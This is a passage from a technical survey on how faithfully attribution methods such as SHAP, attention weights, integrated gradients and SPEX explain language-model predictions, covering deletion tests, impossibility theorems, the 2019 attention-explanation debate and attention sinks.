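$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 average 0.255. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.4 and stay in the same order. Every method now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for many values of π and report the area under the resulting curve.

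They applied it to models that generate text from left to right, using three classification datasets and two that require longer answers. The table shows averages across all five datasets for last-layer attention weights and random scores.

| Model | Measure | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.779 |
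| Mistral-7B | Sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| Mistral-7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.499 |

Keeping the words with high attention weights preserves the output better than keeping random words, but removing them changes the output about as much as removing random words. This could happen if the high-attention words are enough to produce the answer but other words in the text carry the same information.

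The pattern doesn't hold for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where attention beat random scores on both measures (0.619 to 0.510 and 0.416 to 0.377). Attention also beat random scores in ordinary deletion tests of the two smaller models. These tests covered only the classification datasets and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The area under the resulting curve, where higher is better, was 0.276 for attention and 0.231 for random scores with Llama, and 0.302 and 0.238 with Mistral.

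Small differences on the soft measures deserve little weight. In an earlier version of the same paper, attention did worse than random scores on both measures for both models, for instance 0.278 against 0.379 on sufficiency with Llama. The later version averages 15 random samples per text instead of three, but that change alone seems unlikely to reverse an average over thousands of texts.

Huang and Chan also tested their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients and did well on comprehensiveness. They tuned the number of layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then used to evaluate it. This gives it an advantage over methods that weren't tuned this way.

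They did not test SHAP. A soft test requires probabilities, and there is no obvious way to convert negative SHAP scores into them. Setting negative scores to zero would bring back label leakage. Using their absolute values would treat a word that opposes the answer like one that supports it.

### When methods agree with one another

No test is free of such problems. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked whether agreement among several methods is a good reason to trust a ranking. They used internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of tokens.

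Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. They scored 116 of these features for the classifier with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each feature's gradient by its distance from a baseline. To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word.

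| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input | 0.80 |
| SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient times input | 0.42 |
| SHAP and the size of the causal effect | 0.28 |
| SHAP and the direction of the causal effect | −0.16 |

The last figure is not significantly different from zero. The three methods' results agreed fairly well on which features matter, but SHAP predicted the size of the effects only weakly and did not predict their direction.

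The second classifier was linear, so the three methods reduce to the same formula and agree perfectly. Their correlation with the causal effects was still no better, at 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. Methods with different formulas also share any error that comes from the classifier or the background data, if they use the same ones. Agreement between methods therefore mainly shows that they have a lot in common.

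The correlations are low partly because the SHAP scores explain the classifier, whereas the effects come from GPT-2 itself, which may use the features differently. SHAP could describe the classifier perfectly and still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people who study such features want to understand the language model. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 reviews. Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of effects better, but their average correlation with the effects of switching off active features was only about 0.1.

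They also edited sentences so that they knew what caused the change. When they added a clause such as "it was" plus a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. Loncour and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the missing "John".

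### Interventions the model was trained for

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a removal test means little unless the model has learned what removal is. They split faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it, to within a tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

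Here Δℓ is the observed change in the answer's logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores imply. Validity requires an intervention of a kind that occurred in the model's training. They argue that SHAP with its usual replacements fails on validity because zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks make the model extrapolate.

Hase and colleagues had already trained classifiers on incomplete texts for this reason. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did the same by masking tokens during fine-tuning. Given a fully masked text, a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than one that always guesses the most common label, a clear sign that the masks distorted its predictions. Masked fine-tuning removed the problem without reducing accuracy on normal texts, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on two of the tasks.

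Madsen and colleagues apply the idea from the start of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to generate text by restoring masked tokens, so masks appear in every position many times during training. Standard language models are trained only to predict the next token, without masks, so most models in use can't meet the validity condition without further training.

Even Steerling-8B may not fully meet this requirement. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the logit when a mask replaces the token, but they compute it with integrated gradients, which follow a path from the mask's vector to the token's vector. They describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its two ends. The points in between are blends of the two vectors and don't correspond to any token.

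A trained mask token also stands for a hidden word that the model should infer from the rest of the text, rather than for the absence of a word. Predictable words may therefore seem to matter little, as they do when removed words are replaced with a language model's predictions.

The agreement condition raises a separate difficulty for SHAP that better training would not remove. A Shapley value averages a token's effect over all the orders in which tokens can be added, so it need not predict the result of any one removal. In "not good", for example, "good" had a positive Shapley value but a negative leave-one-out score.

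## What can exact Shapley values miss?

Even with unlimited computing power, a deterministic model and an agreed removal rule, computing exact Shapley values for a 20-token prompt would reduce 1,048,576 coalition values to 20 scores. Many different models would produce the same 20 scores, so a reader cannot work out the model's behaviour from them.

### Different models, same scores

The Shapley values of a two-token text don't show how large the interaction between the tokens is. In "not good", the values of −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good" each include half of the −1.2 interaction. A second model with no interaction, which scores "not" alone at −0.8, "good" alone at 0.2 and both together at −0.6, has the same Shapley values. But adding "good" to "not" raises the score by 0.2 in the second model and lowers it by 0.4 in the first. This change is the leave-one-out score of "good". In any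 two-token text, a token's leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction, so it can't be calculated from the Shapley values alone.

The same happens in longer texts. Let *m*(*T*) be the part of the effect that appears only when all the tokens in *T* are present. For a single token this is its separate effect, and for a larger group it is an interaction. Then

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} m(T) \qquad\qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

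Each interaction is split equally among its members, and a token's shares of all its interactions go into one number.

Exact Shapley values can hide a lot when words are redundant. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word alone is enough for a model to rate it negative. The table compares this model with two others.

| Model | Output with neither, one, both | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
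|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0, 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Both words are needed | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Each word adds half | 0, ½, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Deleting one word changes nothing in the first model, removes the whole effect in the second, and halves the output in the third. A reader who sees two scores of ½ may wrongly expect the output to halve in all three.

Repetition also makes strong evidence look weak. Suppose a prompt states the same decisive fact ten times, and any one of the statements is enough to produce the full effect of 1. Each statement then gets a score of 0.1, so an unrelated word that adds 0.2 ranks above each of them.

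*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a numerical version of the second model. Its output is the product of *d* independent features that each average zero. Every coalition except the full one is therefore worth zero, so each feature gets *f*(*x*)/*d*. With two features whose values are 1 and 10, each gets 5.

They blame problems of this kind on the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. A game theory textbook they cite describes it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two". But dropping the axiom would not help here, because the features are interchangeable in this game, and symmetry and efficiency already force the equal split.

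### What people want to know

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the axioms don't address the questions people want explanations for, such as why the model gave this output rather than another. Shapley values compare the output with a base value, often the model's average output, and there may be no realistic input that produces that average. Users usually have a more specific comparison in mind, such as why the model rejected this application and accepted a similar one.

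People also prefer some causes to others. In an example from the philosophy of explanation, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature because it is necessary, while neither mutation is. The example has the same structure as the earlier email filter, so for a beetle with both mutations the Shapley values are again 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. These values also rank the temperature first, which weakens the objection somewhat, but a reader can't tell from a score of 2/3 that the temperature is necessary.

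People also often want to know what to change to raise a score, and exact Shapley values can mislead them. Suppose a person's score is *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* averages 0 with a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of *x* is +2. That person might conclude that a higher *x* would help, but 2 is already the maximum score.

The third use is to judge whether a model is acceptable. Suppose a model's output depends on *A* and *B* together, so each gets a score of ½. If we add *C*, an exact copy of *B*, and use conditional replacements, *A* gets 2/3, and *B* and *C* get 1/6 each. If *B* is a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, its score has dropped by two-thirds although the model treats real people exactly as before. Kumar and colleagues also cite a survey in which data scientists trusted SHAP too much, often without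 accurately understanding its scores, and an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people spot wrong predictions.

### A theorem about guessing

The problem with *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)² is much more general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score can tell a user how the output responds to changes in that feature, for example whether it rises or falls. Their theorem has four premises:

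- The method is complete: it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output over some baseline data as the base value.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. This is a narrower condition than the linearity axiom. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The feature can take any value in an interval around its present one, and some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
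- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever behaviour the user has in mind for that range, the class contains models that behave that way inside it and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

If a model depends on only one feature, the first two premises imply that the feature's score is the output at its present value minus the average output over the baseline. But the user is asking how the model behaves near the present value, and a rich model class contains models whose behaviour there is unrelated to that difference.

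For instance, suppose a feature *x* has a current value of 1 and a baseline value of 0. One model outputs *x*. Another model's output rises in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.1 at *x* = 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at *x* = 1. The feature's Shapley value is 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, even though increasing *x* slightly from its current value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

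Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two local behaviours, the class contains two models that behave in those ways and give the feature the same score. Suppose a user looks at the score and guesses "rising" or "falling". Let *p* be the lowest chance of a correct guess among the rising models, and *q* the lowest chance among the falling ones. The theorem says that

$$p + q \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the score and flips a coin also reaches 1.

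The theorem shows that no rule for reading the scores works for every model in the class, but not that the scores mislead for most trained models. It doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is simple. In a linear model, for example, the scores show how the output responds to changes in the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested less extreme cases. They first studied a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$, with *a* drawn at random. For the baselines they considered, the score's sign disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much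 better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

None of these tests used text, and the theorem does not directly cover tokens that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would include replacing a word with any of many alternatives. The two models of "not good" already demonstrate the problem for simple deletion, because they have the same scores but respond in opposite ways.

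Their remedy is to decide on the question first and then query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 random queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Their formula gives five queries for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow questions. For example, checking whether deleting "good" lowers the score of "not good" takes two runs of the model.

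### Can an irrelevant word get the top score?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a different criticism, based on logic. A set of features guarantees the output if no change to the other features can alter it while those in the set keep their present values. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature ends the guarantee. The paper calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

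*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of four features in which the irrelevant one gets the largest exact Shapley value. The function can be read as an email filter that outputs 1 if a text contains "refund" and exactly two of "late", "broken" and "wet". An email with all four words gets 0. "Late", "broken" and "wet" together guarantee this result, because an email with all three gets 0 with or without "refund". Any set of words that guarantees the 0 must include all three, so "refund" is never needed and counts as irrelevant.

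The Shapley values are computed from the value of each coalition, the set of words that are kept. A coalition's value is the average output when each removed word is equally likely to be present or absent. The table lists these values, which depend only on whether the coalition contains "refund" and how many of the other three words it contains.

| Other words kept | Value without "refund" | Value with "refund" | Difference |
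|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if the coalition keeps none of the other words, exactly two of the three appear with probability 3/8. If the coalition also leaves out "refund", the filter also requires that word to appear, which halves the value to 3/16.

"Refund" is equally likely to join after none, one, two or three of the other words, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, and the other three words are interchangeable, so each gets −23/192, or about −0.12. "Refund", the only irrelevant word, has the largest score in absolute terms.

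The result doesn't depend on the random replacements. If removed words are deleted instead, "refund" gets 1/4 and the others get −1/12 each. Leave-one-out does better here because deleting "refund" changes nothing, while deleting any other word changes the output from 0 to 1. But leave-one-out failed to show the effect of redundant words, so neither score is always better.

Huang and Marques-Silva also show that a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of zero. In an example from their first paper, one feature acts as a switch. The output copies the second feature if the switch is on and the third if it is off. When all three features are on, the switch is relevant because the first two features together guarantee an output of 1. But learning that the switch is on raises the average output by 1/4 when only the second feature is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only the third is known. These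 effects cancel, so the switch's Shapley value is exactly zero.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, on all 16 possible inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature came first on at least one input. Across all combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at most 10% of cases and came first in 0.16%. These rates may not apply to language models, which are very different from random functions of four features. Marques-Silva and Huang later proved that functions like the email filter exist for any number of features from four upwards, but the proof doesn't establish how common they are.

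Whether the positive score for "refund" is a mistake depends on what "irrelevant" means. The filter does use the word, because an email without it can never get a 1. The score correctly reflects that an email containing "refund" is more likely to get a 1 than an average email. The Shapley value measures a word's average effect on the output, whereas the definition of relevance concerns which words guarantee the output.

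Checking the signs of the scores would not always stop a reader from citing an irrelevant feature as a reason. It might rule out "refund", which has a positive score although the output is 0, but Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because "refund" is needed neither to keep the output at 0 nor to change it. A stronger objection from their data is that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign in 11.7% of the functions.

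A guarantee is a very strict standard for a language model, though. If the other words can be anything, a few of them, such as "ignore the review and answer positive", might reverse almost any output. Most of the prompt might then belong to some minimal set, so a yes-or-no measure of relevance would do little to show which words matter most.

Changing the value function resolves the conflict. If a coalition has value 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 when it doesn't, irrelevant features add nothing to any coalition, so they get zero under the null-player axiom. In the email example, "refund" gets 0 and each of the other words gets 1/3. The problem therefore comes from averaging the outputs rather than from Shapley's formula. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest another score that counts how often a feature appears in minimal sets and gives small sets more weight.

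Both repairs take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva note that for one class of logic circuits, exact Shapley values are quick to compute, but deciding which features are relevant is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. For a language model, a program would have to check every possible replacement for the missing words.

### Scoring combinations of tokens

A less drastic response is to report the important interactions between tokens along with each token's separate effect. But a 100-token prompt has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five, so methods that score every group up to a given size become impractical for long texts.

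Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups by assuming that only a few of them matter. They rewrite the value function with a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Each coefficient *F*(*T*) belongs to one group of tokens, *T*, and its term changes sign whenever a token in that group enters or leaves the coalition. For "not good", the coefficients are 0 for the empty group, 0.4 for "not", −0.1 for "good" and −0.3 for the pair. The value of "good" alone is 0.4 − (−0.1) − (−0.3) = 0.8, because adding "good" to the empty coalition changes the sign of the terms for "good" and the pair.

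The Shapley values follow from the same coefficients:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

This gives −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good". The formula leaves out the coefficients of groups with an even number of tokens, so changing the pair's −0.3 wouldn't change the scores.

SPEX looks for the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It runs the model on 256 coalitions chosen so that their transform sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and adds up those in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
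2. It repeats this after switching certain tokens from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its own tokens were switched. The pattern of sign changes then identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message sent over a noisy line.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the bins, which can expose others, and continues until it finds no more.

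SPEX does all this with three different ways of sorting the coefficients. For 1,000 tokens, this takes roughly 40,000 runs of the model, which is far more than most users can run but a tiny fraction of the number of possible coalitions.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two sets of questions with a small Llama model, one requiring facts from several articles and the other requiring counting or arithmetic. They randomly replaced tokens or sentences with an unknown-word marker and measured how well each method's scores reconstructed the model's output. For long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the output up to 20% better than methods that score tokens one at a time.

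*R*² is the share of the variation in the output that the reconstruction explains. In "not good", adding up the Shapley values explains 31% of the variation across the four coalitions. The best possible single-token scores explain 65%, and adding a score for the pair explains all of it. Shapley values do worse because they must exactly match the model's output on the empty and full texts. With three redundant words, any one of which is enough to produce the output, their *R*² falls to −0.9, which is worse than always predicting the average. Correctly computed Shapley values can therefore have a low *R*². The test also uses texts with about half their content missing, so a high *R*² doesn't show that a method describes the model's behaviour on normal prompts equally well.

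In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-token methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if "fails" were positive on its own. SPEX assigns the positive effect to the two words together. For one question with 128 sentences of context, its top group consisted of the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. They asked GPT-4o mini whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" is true or false, and it wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original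 puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but testing the explanation would require telling the same story without the familiar words.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three tokens matters, the pairs within it tend to matter too. In 20 film reviews and 20 image-captioning examples, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important.

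Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well. ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and fits a series of small trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the model again and keeps the largest. Across four datasets, it reconstructed the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression that gives each token one score and sets many scores to zero. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of this comparison because SHAP's *R*² on such tests can fall below zero.

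SPEX and ProxySPEX both depend on assumptions about the model. SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX does worse if a large group of inputs matters but the smaller groups within it do not. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to keep most of the accuracy of their reconstructions, and they acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than one score per token.

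## Do attention weights explain predictions?

Attention weights can be computed in a single run of the model. By 2019, many papers displayed them as heat maps and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the output. Three papers from that year disagreed about whether this interpretation was justified.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different output. They mostly tested bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The network produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each position. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

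They first compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores and with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on hospital notes, and the average between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary, which lowers τ. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much higher.

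They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The output often changed very little, even when one word had held most of the weight. For the scathing film review in which attention highlighted "waste", the median change in output was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the adversarial weights they found differed from the originals almost as much as two sets of weights can.

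The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes. Shuffling changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words in such notes are reliable signs of the disease.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Some models had two attention layers, one over the words in each sentence and one over the sentences, and they tested only the last layer.

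In the recurrent models of this kind, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. The weights were still somewhat informative, since removing the top sentence nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. In the exceptions, the two sentences usually had similar weights.

Serrano and Smith also removed the vectors entering the attention layer one at a time until the model's decision changed. Ranking the vectors by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Attention failed a modest test, since the weights had to rank only these vectors by importance, not the original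 words.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the adversarial weights separately for each text and inserted them into a trained model. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, so testing it with weights that training would not produce reveals little about its learned weights. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one. An average IMDb film review has 179 tokens, and a classifier with two labels reduces their vectors to a single number, so many different sets of weights will give the same result.

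They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, F1 (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They couldn't learn much about attention by replacing the weights on such a task, so they dropped both news datasets. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then trained complete adversarial models to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although models with very different weights copied the predictions less accurately than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. On the IMDb reviews, one adversary had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

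Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the two sets of weights by using each set to guide a simpler network that processes every word separately. The table gives that network's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
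| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best guide on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. This suggests that ordinary training leads attention towards informative words. But it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a fixed list of emotional words would probably also be a good guide for film reviews.

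The adversarial models also remain a problem for anyone who relies on heat maps, because they predict accurately but have misleading attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry researchers who want "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention, but they still consider the weights usable as plausible explanations.

### Why shuffling changed so little

The attention layer in these models outputs the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the hidden state at position *i*. If every position has the same hidden state *h*, the average is

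$$\sum_i \alpha_i h = h \sum_i \alpha_i = h$$

whatever the weights are. The hidden states of an LSTM are not identical, but each one can contain information from the whole text. The more similar they are, the less the weights matter.

Results from models that mix less information support this account. Jain and Wallace also tested a network in which each position's vector depends only on its own word, and the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84. In Serrano and Smith's models without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients, or better.

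Training can also make the hidden states more distinct. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) did this with LSTMs, and shuffling the attention weights then changed the outputs significantly. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, kept each hidden state close to its word, for example by penalising the distance between the hidden state and the word's vector. They conclude that attention can then give faithful interpretations of recurrent models.

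Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, instead trained the attention weights to match words that people had marked as the reason for a label. This improved performance by 4 to 8 points and made the weights a better guide to the words the model relied on. All these remedies require training a model for the purpose, so they don't help explain an existing language model.

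### From one layer to hundreds of heads

Most of the models in the 2019 dispute had one attention layer, right before the prediction. Llama 3.2 3B, a fairly small transformer, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so it has 672 attention weights for every pair of positions. Most of these heads work on vectors that already combine several tokens.

Attention is also only part of what happens in a layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a layer in a form that simplifies to

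$$z_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, W^{h} x_j \qquad\qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = z_i + F(z_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position *i*, which the residual path carries forward without using any attention weight. The matrix $W^h$ transforms the vectors that head *h* collects. *F* is the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and can amplify, reverse or cancel what the heads have added. An attention map shows only the α's, not the effects of $W^h$, the residual path or *F*.

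### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.7 and token B a weight of 0.3. With a weight of 1, A's value vector would move the output by 0.1 and B's by 2. Their contributions are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so B contributes more than eight times as much as A despite having less than half its weight.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) correct for this by multiplying each weight by its transformed value vector and measuring the length (norm) of the result. They applied this method to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks where one piece of text ends, receives very large attention weights. But the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its transformed value vector was −0.69, so the separator contributes little to an attention head's output even when its weight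 is large. Commas and full stops showed the same pattern more weakly, at −0.25, and ordinary words showed almost none, at −0.06.

BERT also appears to play down common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but a word's attention weight was practically unrelated to its frequency, so a map of attention weights would not show this effect.

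The correction still leaves out direction. Two value vectors can have the same length but move the output by +0.6 and −0.6, so that their effects cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that this marker received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B.

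*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. No head had one when the text repeated a single token, because every position then had the same vector and the attention spread out.

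Softmax is at least part of the cause. It makes the weights sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a convenient place for spare attention because every later position can attend to it and it never takes in information from any other token.

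Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. A heat map would then colour the start marker darkly, although the head is nearly inactive.

Sinks do serve a purpose. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma's vectors if they had first removed the start marker. But the marker is present in every prompt, so it can't explain why two prompts led to different answers.

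A simple remedy is to leave out the first token and rescale the other weights. If the first token had 0.8 of the attention, this multiplies every other weight by five, so a weight of 0.04 becomes 0.2. In an inactive head, that mostly magnifies noise. Removing only the first token can also miss other sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that two formatting tokens from the chat template became sinks from about layer 22 of a DeepSeek model.

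The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports attention sinks in image models as well as text models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists newer designs, such as gated attention, that aim to reduce these sinks.

### For or against the output?

Attention weights don't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction. Suppose a review praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage", and a model rates the review negative. "Good" counted against that rating and "horrible" counted for it, but both words get positive attention weights. Norm-corrected weights have the same limitation because they are based on vector lengths, which are never negative.

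Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute terms, removes it and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$$

If the score is positive, removing the token should lower the confidence, which makes Δ*C* positive. The test counts a violation if the score and Δ*C* have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three removal rules: deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention. The table shows the share of violations for attention alone and for attention combined with its gradient. The gradient indicates whether more attention to the token would raise or lower the output.

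| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In roughly three to four cases out of ten, the token with the most attention counted against the answer. The scores in the third row are never negative either, yet they produce far fewer violations than attention alone, so the missing sign is only part of the problem. Attention is probably also highest on some tokens that hardly matter, and removing these can move the confidence slightly in either direction.

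Other faithfulness tests can miss this error. On two of the image models, attention had a violation rate of about 40% but still did well on sufficiency. Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images, and the text results come from older networks. The percentages therefore may not apply to current language models, but attention weights have no sign in those models either.

### Attention rollout

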